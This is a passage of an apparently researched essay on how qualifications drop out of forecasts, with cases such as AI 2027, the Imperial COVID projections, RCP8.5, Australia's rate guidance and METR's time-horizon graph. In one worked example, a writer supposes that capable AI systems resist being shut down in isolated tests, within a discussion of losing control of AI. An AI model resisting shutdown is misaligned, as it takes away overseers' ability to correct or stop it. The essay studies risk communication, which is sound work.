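The curve reaches infinity after 45 months whether AI can initially do tasks that take 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of titotal's corrections and paid him $500, but still considered superhuman coding by 2027 a serious possibility. An updated version of the model had median dates of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coding, with a 25–40% chance of it by the end of 2027.

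Kokotajlo explained that the team took the story's date, 2027, from his median in early 2024, and that the later modelling pushed his median back to 2028. Many readers had assumed that this model produced the date. Lifland estimated that the model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario. He considered adding a notice that it relied on intuitive estimates, but worried that people outside the field would then dismiss it altogether. The notice would still have been right, because readers who mistake a rough check for the source of a date will trust the date too much.

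### Is "only a scenario" a retreat?

A more serious charge is that writers enjoy the attention a prediction gets, then reply that it was only a scenario when somebody challenges it. Philosophers call this retreat to a more easily defended claim a motte-and-bailey argument.

The foreword to *AI 2027* gives the charge some support. In it, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote of "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions" so that people could later judge who was right, which is inconsistent with claiming to have predicted nothing.

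But the authors published their later medians, however obscurely, on the day the scenario came out, so they did not invent the defence under pressure. They also graded their own predictions and reported that events were moving more slowly than they had predicted, which people hiding behind the word "scenario" don't usually do.

A writer can avoid the suspicion by saying in advance which parts of a story are predictions. *AI 2027* could have opened with a short list of its probabilities that AI would automate programming by the end of 2027 and that a superintelligence would follow within a year. The names, the spies and the conversations in the White House would then clearly be illustrations.

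### The Citrini memo

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which it wrote with Alap Shah. The piece is written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, American shares have fallen 38% and unemployment has reached 10.2% (Fortune, 2026). Companies have replaced office workers with AI, the workers have stopped spending, and the lost sales have pushed companies to cut more jobs.

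OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* reproduces the memo's preface, which plainly states that "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction" and that it might prepare readers for "potential left tail risks", meaning bad outcomes with a low probability. According to Askwho Casts AI, a podcast that narrated the memo, the ending returns readers to February 2026 and presents the crisis as something they can still prepare for.

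On Monday, share prices fell. *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by the newsletter writer Linas, reported that IBM lost nearly 13% and the investment firm KKR 9%, and that 16 million people read the memo on X. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's fall may have been the first caused partly by self-published fiction.

The memo may have contributed to that day's fall in share prices, but investors were also worrying about new American tariffs. IBM's shares fell 13% after Anthropic announced that its AI could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language on which many of IBM's customers depend, so IBM's fall is a poor measure of the memo's effect.

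A fall in prices also doesn't prove that investors took the story for a forecast. Suppose the memo raised an investor's estimate of the chance of such a crash from 2% to 7%. If shares would lose 38% in the crash, they are now worth about 2% less to her (0.05 × 0.38), even though she still sees a 93% chance that it won't happen. Other investors may have sold only because they expected everyone else to.

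Some journalists kept the disclaimer. Fortune called the memo "financial fiction", and Bloomberg described it similarly. But Fortune also wrote that the trading firm Citadel Securities "systematically debunks" the scenario with current economic data. The word "debunks" implies that the scenario was a claim that something is true. Data from February 2026 can show that a crisis hasn't started, or that it is improbable, but they can't refute a statement that it might happen by 2028. Linas made the better objection that, for the story to come true, change would have to happen at 10 to 12 times the pace of any historical precedent while every force that might slow it failed at once. This objection bears directly on the story's probability because these conditions would all have to hold together.

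The scenario omits that probability. "Tail risk" suggests a small number, but an investor can't tell whether it means 1% or 15%, and the difference would matter a lot to anyone deciding whether to sell.

The economist Paul Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compared the episode with Orson Welles's 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which sounded like news of a Martian invasion. Krugman wrote that thousands of Americans panicked despite occasional announcements that it was a drama. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that few people were listening and that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic, so the broadcast is weak evidence that disclaimers fail.

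### Four remedies

Of the remedies, presenting several scenarios has the best evidence behind it. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman showed in 1995 that people who explain one outcome become less biased towards it if they also explain a second. Explaining an implausible second outcome didn't help.

*AI 2027* has two endings, one of which avoids disaster, but they share the same events until late 2027, so readers see only one timeline for AI progress. Harms also thought that the hopeful ending depended on "wildly optimistic miracles". If readers agree, that ending probably does little to make the disaster seem less likely to them. A third story, in which AI research stalls for five years, would have done more to keep readers from taking the dates as a prediction.

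CFG, a European think tank, built its AI scenarios by listing 25 factors that could shape the technology's course and then varying them. This makes the stories more likely to differ in ways that matter. Writers who publish three scenarios should still say how probable they think each one is, because readers may otherwise take the middle one as the forecast or assume all three are equally likely.

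A useful probability for a story covers the whole class of outcomes that the story illustrates, such as "AI progress at least this fast", to which Alexander gave about 20%. The probability that every detail comes true is practically zero, so stating it is uninformative. Experiments show that numbers help when they appear beside a single sentence, but those experiments did not use long stories, and a reader may well forget a percentage after twenty pages.

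**Leaving the date out of the title** could plausibly help keep a scenario from being read as a prediction, because some people see only the title. Nobody seems to have tested this. The drawback is that a year attracts attention, and one of Kokotajlo's defenders argued that a title without one would have drawn fewer readers. Kokotajlo's team evidently still sees the appeal of including a year, since it called its next scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*.

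**Reminders inside the text.** Research on fiction suggests that a label at the top of a story does little to keep readers from believing what it says. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock reported in 2000 that a story changed readers' beliefs about as much when they were told it was fiction as when they were told it was true. Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006) planted factual errors in short stories and later tested students' general knowledge. A warning before the story did not stop students from repeating the errors, but they repeated fewer when they had to press a key each time they noticed one.

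These studies concern beliefs about the present, so they don't show how reminders affect forecasts. But they give a reason to doubt that a preface like Citrini's is enough to keep readers from taking the story as a prediction, and some reason to hope that frequent interruptions would help. *AI 2027* has such interruptions, including a box on why its forecasts are much less certain after 2026. A reader caught up in the plot can skip a box, so a sentence in the story itself is probably safer.

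### A story for the worked example

The writer in the worked example puts the chance of losing control of AI by the end of 2040 at 12%. If she wants to show how it might happen, her private note already contains the probabilities for a set of stories:

| Class of outcomes | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI does most AI research by the end of 2030, and people lose control by the end of 2040 | 10% |
| AI does most AI research by the end of 2030, and people keep control | 40% |
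| AI doesn't do most AI research by the end of 2030, and people lose control by the end of 2040 | 2% |
| AI doesn't do most AI research by the end of 2030, and people keep control | 48% |

The story she most wants to tell belongs to the first row. If she publishes only that story, readers will spend an hour imagining something she thinks has a 10% chance of happening. She could add a shorter story for each of the two large rows. The one for the second row would be especially useful, because she would have to explain what people did differently.

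She could call the piece "Three Futures for AI Research" and begin the first story with "I think there is about a 10% chance that events go broadly this way, with AI doing most AI research by the end of 2030 and people losing control of it by the end of 2040. I invented the company, the months and the accident in the laboratory, and I don't expect any of these details to come true."

At the turning point halfway through, she could interrupt the story to write, "In the next story, the engineers notice the fault here and shut the system down. I think that outcome is more likely."

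## Publishing projections that hold only under stated conditions

Many warnings about AI consist only of a number and a condition. Some readers forget the condition and remember only the number. Others wrongly conclude that there is no danger at all if the condition doesn't hold.

### How people hear "if"

In 1971 the linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky illustrated the second error with the sentence "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." Strictly, the speaker hasn't said what happens if the lawn isn't mown, and might pay anyway. Most hearers would still conclude that they won't get the money unless they mow. Geis and Zwicky called this shift from "if A then B" to "if A then B, and only if A" conditional perfection.

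Grice's maxim of quantity explains why the inference is tempting. A speaker who meant to pay in any case would have had no reason to mention the lawn. *Conditional Strengthening* (von Fintel, 2001) gives a more specific account, in which the inference depends on the question the speaker is answering. Somebody who asks "How can I earn five dollars?" will take the answer as a complete list of ways to earn it, but the answer to "What do I get for mowing the lawn?" doesn't cover other ways to earn the money.

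Experiments disagree about whether and when people take "if" to mean "if and only if". Evcen, Bale and Barner found in three experiments that this inference depended on both the question and what the speaker seemed to know. *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection* (Rips, 2017) reported that people treated the stated condition as a complete list, but that background questions did not seem to trigger this. In the two experiments in *Focus Influences the Presence of Conditional Perfection* (Farr, 2011), people drew the inference significantly more often when the if-clause was stressed, and infrequently when it wasn't. *Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives* (Liu and Barthel, 2021) found no sign in two experiments that German readers drew it.

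So the inference is far from automatic. We can only guess how often readers draw it from published warnings, but warnings probably encourage it, because they usually explain what would cause the disaster and how people can avoid it.

The writer in the worked example could say, "If AI systems do most AI research by the end of 2030, there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI by the end of 2040." A reader who takes "if" to mean "only if" will think the risk is zero without automated research, but she puts it at 4% in that case. A reader who forgets the condition will mistake the 20% for her overall estimate, which is 12%.

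A condition is easy to forget when it comes at the end of a sentence. In March 2020, O'Hare (2020) reported that the coronavirus outbreak "would likely have caused 40 million deaths" that year, and ended the sentence with "in the absence of any preventative measures". If someone cuts that final phrase, the sentence is still grammatical but reads as an alarming forecast.

### Half a million British deaths

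On 16 March 2020, a week before Britain's first lockdown, researchers at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). They simulated how people would infect each other with the new virus at home, school, work and elsewhere. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, and that 0.9% of infected people would die. They projected that if nothing slowed the virus, 81% of the population would catch it and about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die, not counting extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

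Ferguson and colleagues projected 510,000 deaths for a case they did not expect, the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". This condition was stricter than "if the government does nothing", because it also required that people not change their behaviour without orders, and the researchers wrote that people very probably would.

They gave figures for other cases too:

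| What Britain does | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 |
| Isolates cases, quarantines their households and keeps over-70s apart, for three to four months | About 250,000 |
| Isolates cases, quarantines households, and makes everyone keep their distance whenever intensive-care cases rise | 85,000–98,000 over two years |
| All the measures in the row above, and closes schools and universities when cases rise | 8,700–39,000 over two years |

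The second row shows why an "only if" reading is wrong. A reader who inferred that the deaths would happen only if the government did nothing would have accepted the milder measures, under which about 250,000 people were still projected to die.

On 25 March, with the lockdown in force, Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that British deaths might now stay below 20,000. Commentators said he had drastically cut his forecast. He replied the next day that his estimate for an uncontrolled epidemic had not changed and that the new figure was for the restrictions now in place. That figure was well within the range his team had published nine days earlier for the strictest measures. But the team had put the totals for those measures in tables on pages 13 and 14, and in the summary had warned of "hundreds of thousands of deaths" under milder ones. Most people who followed the news had probably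 seen figures for only one scenario, so a figure for another looked like a new forecast.

Reassuring projections need their conditions stated as much as alarming ones do. In this case the lower figure turned out to be the misleading one, as more than 150,000 people in the United Kingdom died of the disease within two years. The low projections depended on restrictions returning as soon as intensive-care cases passed a threshold, and on distancing being in force for roughly three-quarters of the time. The government lifted and reimposed its restrictions on a different schedule, and more infectious variants appeared.

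A report can present both branches of a conditional projection so that they are hard to separate. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases* summarises another British modelling study in two consecutive sentences. The first gives 350,000 deaths if nobody tries to slow the epidemic, and the second gives 50,000 under the strictest lockdown.

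### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate scientists made a longer-lasting mistake with a scenario called RCP8.5. Researchers published it in 2011 as one of four emissions pathways, so that different climate models could run on the same inputs. The 8.5 stands for the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that human activity would be trapping by 2100. In 2013, the IPCC's best estimate for this pathway was 4.3 °C of warming by the last two decades of the century.

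The high-emissions outcome in RCP8.5 depended on governments adopting no climate policy, the population growing fast, clean technology improving slowly, and coal use rising several times over. Hausfather (2019) explains in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that the scenario's developers chose it from around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available, so about nine in ten of those had lower emissions. The developers attached no likelihood to it.

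Hundreds of scientific papers nevertheless called the scenario "business as usual", although it combined several unlikely developments. UnHerd picked out one whose title begins "Business-as-usual will lead to super and ultra-extreme heatwaves". The title reads as a prediction because "business as usual" suggests the present course and "will" has replaced "would".

Scientists still dispute who was responsible for the confusion over RCP8.5. Its makers, Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011), described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning one at the high end of the business-as-usual range. Keywan Riahi later told Hausfather, "I wished I would have been clearer". Hausfather calls the result a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate modellers who used them. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and persistent critic of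 the scenario, said in the New York Times article *Why scientists retired the dire climate scenario used for over a decade* (2026) that "the community got off on a bad track very early on", when it created the set of scenarios.

The "business as usual" label also had defenders. In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and Mann (2020) objected the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. Pielke's *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead* (2026) quotes Christopher Field and Marcia McNutt, who defended the label in 2021. By 2022 the IPCC had sided with the critics on this point. Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5* quotes its conclusion that high-end scenarios help researchers explore severe risks, but that nobody should present them as ordinary projections of business as usual.

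Pielke is probably right to look at the design of the set of pathways. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four without climate policy, so a climate modeller who wanted to show a world without policy had no other pathway to run. Clearer wording from Riahi would not have changed that. The detailed social and economic scenarios that should have provided more choice came out about five years late.

In April, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) published the design of a new set of climate scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They wrote that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor had become "implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. In May, President Trump posted that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney,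 Keating and Hausfather (2026) replied in *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* that the IPCC doesn't produce the scenarios and that they were never forecasts. Both points are correct, but years of papers about "business as usual" had made RCP8.5 look very much like a forecast.

Researchers named the new scenarios after their emissions. The table shows four of the seven, with median warming by 2100 and 90% ranges from Hausfather's explainer *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026):

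| Name | Condition | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back their climate policies | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | Governments freeze their policies as they stood in 2025 | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9) |
| Low | Emissions fall fast enough to keep warming likely below 2 °C | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.7) |
| Very Low | Warming is back near 1.5 °C by 2100, after exceeding it as little as plausible | 1.6 °C (1.1–2.5) |

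The other three change course partway, as the name "High-to-Low" suggests. No scenario in the set is a "baseline" without climate policy.

These names are a clear improvement, because nobody can mistake "High" for the usual state of affairs. But they still omit the condition, and Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities. They say only that they expect the extremes to be less likely than the scenarios between them, and that nobody should consider Medium the "most likely" scenario. Many readers who see High, Medium and Low will do so anyway. "Policies Frozen in 2025" would have been a clumsier name, but anyone who cited the scenario by name would also have stated its condition.

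### "2024 at the earliest"

In February 2021, the Reserve Bank of Australia made a conditional statement about its main interest rate, then 0.1%, and the public took it as a promise. The Bank's board said that it would not raise the rate until inflation was "sustainably within" its target of 2–3%, and that it did not expect this "until 2024 at the earliest". The first statement is a rule, and the second is a forecast of when the rule would permit a rise.

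Many Australians understood that interest rates would stay where they were until 2024, and some took out home loans on that basis. The Reserve Bank of Australia raised its rate in May 2022, when its board judged that inflation had met the Bank's condition for an increase. The Bank had followed its rule, but its forecast of when the condition would be met was at least 20 months too late.

Philip Lowe, the Bank's governor, had tried to correct the misreading early. When a journalist used the word "pledge" in February 2021, he answered, "I haven't pledged anything." In November 2022 he apologised to borrowers. The NZ Herald quoted him as saying that "people did not hear the caveats" and calling that "a failure on our part".

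The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* explains why people focused on the year 2024 and overlooked the conditions attached to it. A year is easier to remember than a set of economic conditions, and the Bank repeated "2024" month after month. It was also holding down the interest rate on government bonds due in April 2024, which made the year look like a commitment. The conditions were also hard to follow. When Philip Lowe, then the Bank's governor, mentioned that wages would probably have to grow by more than 3% a year, some commentators took this for a separate target.

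According to research cited in the review, when a central bank gives both a date and a condition, the media and the markets are likely to focus on the date rather than the condition. One study of households found that guidance about interest rates affected people's expectations for longer than guidance about the economy did.

The most uncomfortable admission is that the board considered describing the uncertainty more fully but decided against it, fearing that this would "muddy" its message of support and weaken the policy. The Bank wanted people to borrow and spend, so it had a reason to sound sure. It also did not say publicly what it would do if the economy recovered quickly, as it then did. People who warn about AI face a similar temptation, because a caveat can weaken a call to action.

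The Bank of Canada handled its date somewhat better. In October 2020 it tied the date to "our current projection", in which its condition would not be met until 2023. Six months later it moved the date to the second half of 2022. It raised rates in March 2022, earlier than even the revised date, but Canadians had at least seen the date change. The Australian bank now prefers guidance that covers a short period, has few conditions and usually names no date.

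### Warnings that defeat themselves

Ferguson's report helped persuade the British government to act, so the condition for its projection of 510,000 deaths no longer held. The same can happen with any warning about a preventable harm. If the warning persuades people to prevent the harm, those who remember only the projected number conclude that the warning was wrong and count it against its author.

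An author could try to avoid this by publishing a single forecast that allows for the effect of the warning. Suppose that an adviser in March 2020 thought there was a 90% chance that the government would take the strictest measures, with 20,000 deaths, and a 10% chance that it would do nothing, with 510,000. Her expected number of deaths would be

0.9 × 20,000 + 0.1 × 510,000 = 69,000.

If she published only that, a minister might take 69,000 as the result of doing nothing and decide that a lockdown wasn't worth it. The forecast, which assumed a lockdown, would then have helped prevent one. Overall probabilities of an AI catastrophe have the same weakness. Christiano's figures, for instance, already allowed for people's efforts to prevent a bad outcome, so anyone who thinks the figures are low enough to stop those efforts has misread them. The two branches avoid this problem because each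 describes what follows from a choice without assuming which choice people will make.

Someone whose warning was groundless can also use self-defeat as an excuse, since they can always claim that people averted the disaster by heeding the warning. If they published only a number, without the conditions it depended on, nobody can check that claim.

### Telling an averted harm from a false alarm

The timing is the easiest thing to check. If infections were already falling before anybody changed their behaviour, the change could not have caused the fall.

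Comparison with places that did less is more informative, but those places usually differ in other ways too. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Critics pointed out that countries such as Italy had done far less and also had few problems. Defenders replied that those countries depended less on old software and had received repaired products from foreign suppliers. The comparison therefore didn't establish whether the larger repair efforts had been necessary.

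The best evidence often comes from quantities that don't depend on whether people act. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.4%. Researchers could measure that rate with or without a lockdown. If it had turned out to be 0.1%, the projection of 510,000 deaths would have fallen to about 57,000, and the original figure would have been a false alarm whatever people did.

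Rerunning a disputed model is much weaker evidence. In June 2020, Imperial researchers estimated that 3.2 million people in 11 European countries would have died by 4 May without restrictions. According to Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), that meant lockdowns had saved about 3.1 million lives, 470,000 of them in the UK. But the estimate assumed that without restrictions people would have carried on as before while the epidemic grew, which Ferguson and colleagues had thought very unlikely in March. Some of those 3.1 million people would have stayed at home without an order, so the estimate attributes too many saved lives to the restrictions.

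The dispute over RCP8.5 shows how to divide the credit. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, compared three figures for warming by 2100:

- about 4.5 °C under RCP8.5
- about 3.5 °C as the average of the no-policy scenarios in the literature
- 2.8 °C under current policies, by their estimate in May 2026.

Of the 1.7 °C fall, about 0.7 °C is attributed to cheaper clean energy and climate policy, because that is the distance from what no-policy scenarios typically showed. The remaining 1 °C is the difference between a typical scenario and an extreme one, so it does not reflect progress. Trump's post treats the entire 1.7 °C as a mistake and leaves out the effect of clean energy and policy. *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (King, 2026) explains the change in its headline with the words "because action is making a difference", without mentioning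 that the old scenario was extreme to begin with.

Hausfather and colleagues admit that nobody can know where the world was heading. Many of the no-policy scenarios date from the late 2010s, when clean energy had already become cheaper, so 0.7 °C may be slightly too low. Some of the fall in costs would have happened without climate policy. Still, the calculation is possible only because researchers had published many alternative scenarios before anyone knew the outcome.

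When people warn about AI, they could prepare for the same argument by also naming an observation that would count against the warning even if governments act. The writer in the worked example might say: "I expect more capable AI systems to resist being shut down when researchers test them in isolation, without the usual safeguards. If such tests find no resistance by the end of 2030, I will halve my estimates, whatever the law says by then." If the tests found no resistance, she couldn't credit a new law, because the law couldn't have prevented it.

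### Rewriting a warning about AI

Her original sentence was "There is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI by the end of 2040 if AI systems do most AI research by the end of 2030."

The smallest fix is to put the condition first. If a sentence opens with "If AI systems do most AI research by the end of 2030", nobody can cut the end off and still have a complete claim, though a careless journalist can still quote only the second half. Farr's experiments also suggest that drawing attention to the condition may encourage readers to misread "if" as "only if".

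Once she adds the second branch, a 4% chance if AI systems are not doing most AI research by then, readers can't conclude that the chance in that case is zero. The two figures need to be next to each other, in the same type and with the same event and date. The Imperial team had published its lower totals, but they were on page 13 and helped it little.

She also has to say that she thinks the two branches are equally likely. Otherwise, readers could take "the end of 2030" as a forecast that AI will be doing most AI research by then, just as Australia's "2024" was taken as a forecast.

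The last part, naming an action that would change the outcome, takes more care than it seems to. Her 4% covers every case in which AI systems are not doing most AI research by 2030, whatever the reason. In most of those cases, AI has simply turned out to be harder to build than people expected. In a few, governments have stopped companies from automating the research. Suppose she gives a 3% risk to the cases of slow progress, which make up four-fifths of this branch, and an 8% risk to the cases of a ban, which make up the other fifth. The average is

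0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 8% = 4%.

A government that read only a forecaster's "20% if it happens, 4% if it doesn't" would expect a ban to cut the risk to 4%. She thinks a ban would leave it at 8%, because the technology would still be within reach and somebody might break the rules. A probability conditional on what people will observe can differ from one conditional on what they decide to do, and policymakers need the second.

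Her full version could read:

"If AI systems are doing most AI research by the end of 2030, I think there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI by the end of 2040. If they aren't, I think the chance is 4%, mainly because that would probably mean AI had proved harder to build. I consider the two cases equally likely. If governments forbade companies to automate AI research, I think the risk would fall to about 8% rather than 4%, because some companies might do it in secret."

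If she has room for only one sentence, she can drop the ban and the reasons but should keep both branches: "If AI systems do most AI research by the end of 2030, which I think is as likely as not, I put the chance that people lose control of AI by the end of 2040 at 20%, and otherwise at 4%."

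## Keeping qualifications in headlines, charts and summaries

Most people who hear about a claim will read somebody else's shortened version of it. Suppose the writer in the worked example publishes her estimates, and a press office, a newspaper, a social media user and a chatbot shorten them in turn. These versions are invented:

| Version | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Report | "If AI systems are doing most AI research by the end of 2030, I think there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI by the end of 2040. If they aren't, I think the chance is 4%." | – |
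| Press release | "Automating AI research would bring a 20% risk of losing control of AI by 2040, report finds" | The 4%, the 2030 date, and any sign that this is a personal judgement |
| Headline | "20% risk of losing control of AI by 2040, report finds" | The condition |
| Social media post | "One in five chance we lose control of AI" | The date and the source |
| Chatbot's summary | "Experts put the risk of losing control of AI at 20%" | The fact that only one person made the estimate |

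Her overall estimate was 12%. The headline writer made the worst cut, but the press office had already removed the 4% figure, which would have shown a careful journalist that the condition mattered.

### From the paper to the news

Research on health news suggests that many distortions begin before a journalist is involved. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

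| Exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented more strongly as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals or cells applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues didn't study forecasts, but changing "might increase" to "increases" is much like dropping a condition.

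Press officers may exaggerate because they expect it to bring more coverage. For causal claims, 57% of exaggerated press releases led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. Chance could explain that difference, though the data are also consistent with an advantage of up to 22 percentage points.

Caveats also pass from press releases into news stories. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covers a further 534 press releases from scientific journals. When a press release warned that a correlation might not show a cause, 46% of the resulting stories included such a warning, compared with 10% when the release had no warning. Press releases with the warning also received coverage more often (63% against 47%), although they may have differed in other ways.

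A randomised trial gave weaker results. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, worked with nine British press offices on 312 press releases. For some, chosen at random, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence. For some, they suggested an explicit statement about whether the study could show a cause. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested changes to the press release's headline and main claims, and 52% when they hadn't. News stories included an explicit statement about cause 15% of the time when the researchers had suggested one and 10% when they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

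The effects were small partly because the press offices rejected 45 of the 111 statements the researchers suggested, and partly because many press releases in the comparison group were already careful. When Adams and colleagues sorted the press releases by their final content, 20% of the stories carried a statement about cause if the press release had one, and none did if it didn't, but that comparison is no longer randomised. Neither change noticeably reduced coverage.

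Press offices can improve, too. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found fewer such overstatements after the 2014 study came out, though something else may have caused the drop.

A caveat in the press release therefore makes a caveat in the news more likely, but in both studies most journalists still left it out. So the main claim needs to be accurate even without it.

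### What people saw in METR's graph

METR's time-horizon graph plots AI models by release date and by the length of the software tasks they complete 50% of the time, measured by how long those tasks take humans. Many people have taken it to show how long AI can work alone, or how soon it will replace them. In *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, Thompson (2026) proposed that, as a general rule, a measure that becomes a meme loses precision as it gains popularity.

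METR corrects the most common misreadings of its time-horizon graph on the same page as the graph. It explains that the time horizon is not how long AI can act autonomously, and that a two-hour horizon does not mean AI can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. Nor does an eight-hour horizon mean that AI can automate all jobs, because the tasks are mostly in software, they are tidier than most real work, and the human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project.

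Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, published a longer correction with METR in January 2026. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that METR intended those error bars to be taken seriously, and that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Horizons for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

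He also warned against handing an AI every task shorter than its horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. He still defended the long-run trend, which was then a doubling every six or seven months.

Kwa didn't expect corrections to help much. He thought that others would "strip out all the caveats" whatever METR did, Huckins (2026) reported in *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, an article for MIT Technology Review. Summaries of that article support Kwa's view. One website's AI-written summary called METR "MITs nonprofit research group". AInauten News' *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* described the graph as a bar chart of "autonomous replication and hacking tasks".

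Writers who were trying to be careful also dropped qualifications. Gary Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026 to calm people who had seen METR's time horizon estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. He rightly stressed that the graph covers software tasks at a 50% success rate, and that the version for 80% success looks "less ominous". But he gave the horizon as "up to sixteen hours now", which turned a lower bound into an upper bound. The summary of a podcast interview with METR's Beth Barnes, *The most important graph in AI right now*, gave the success rate but left out the kind of task.

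| Version | Wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI summary of Huckins | Tasks that would take people "around five hours", with a range of two to 20 | The 50% and the limit to software |
| Thompson | "computing tasks that take humans more than 14 hours" | The 50% and the interval |
| Marcus | "it's up to sixteen hours now" | "At least" |
| *The most important graph in AI right now* | "a 50% chance" of completing a task that takes an expert an hour | The limit to software |

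Each qualification appears in at least one of the four examples, so each can be kept. But a time horizon needs at least four qualifications (the success rate, the kind of task, the human time and the uncertainty), and a writer in a hurry keeps two or three.

### Does the graph invite the misreading?

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis blamed social media posts for extending METR's findings to tasks in general, which METR's paper didn't claim to do.

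Nathan Witkin blames METR as well. In *Against the METR graph*, he points out that METR introduced its measure as "the length of tasks AI agents can complete". The phrase leaves out the 50% success rate and the word "software", so anyone who repeated it faithfully would have misled people. He is right about this, and METR could have prevented it by adding a few words.

He also criticizes what the graph appears to measure. The shaded band around the trend line looks narrow, but like METR's other intervals, it leaves out errors in the human times. Witkin estimates that METR had only about three successful human attempts per task, many by people its staff already knew. When METR tested some problems from its own code, its engineers solved them 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired. A task rated at "five hours for a human" can therefore take an hour or less for someone who knows the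 code.

Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph "cannot be saved". If all the human times were too long by the same factor, the doubling rate would be unchanged, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis barely changed it. Witkin replies that the errors may be larger for long tasks than for short ones, which would make the true trend slower. Kwa partly concedes this. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

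A better label for the vertical axis would be "Length of software task that AI completes half the time (working time of a skilled newcomer)". It is clumsy, but it would appear in a screenshot of the chart, unlike METR's answers to common questions.

### What language models leave out

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested ten language models on 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, producing 4,900 summaries. The study checked the summaries for changes that broadened a finding, such as extending a result from the patients in a trial to patients in general, putting a past result in the present tense, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

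One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" and omitted the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the summaries did:

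| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy led every model in the table except Claude to draw broad conclusions more often. Across the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested, telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). If half of a model's ordinary summaries had a broad conclusion, the instruction would raise the share to about 66%. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling somebody not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested this.

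The models also did worse than medical experts. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in those the experts had written for other doctors. The gap might have been smaller if press officers had written the human summaries.

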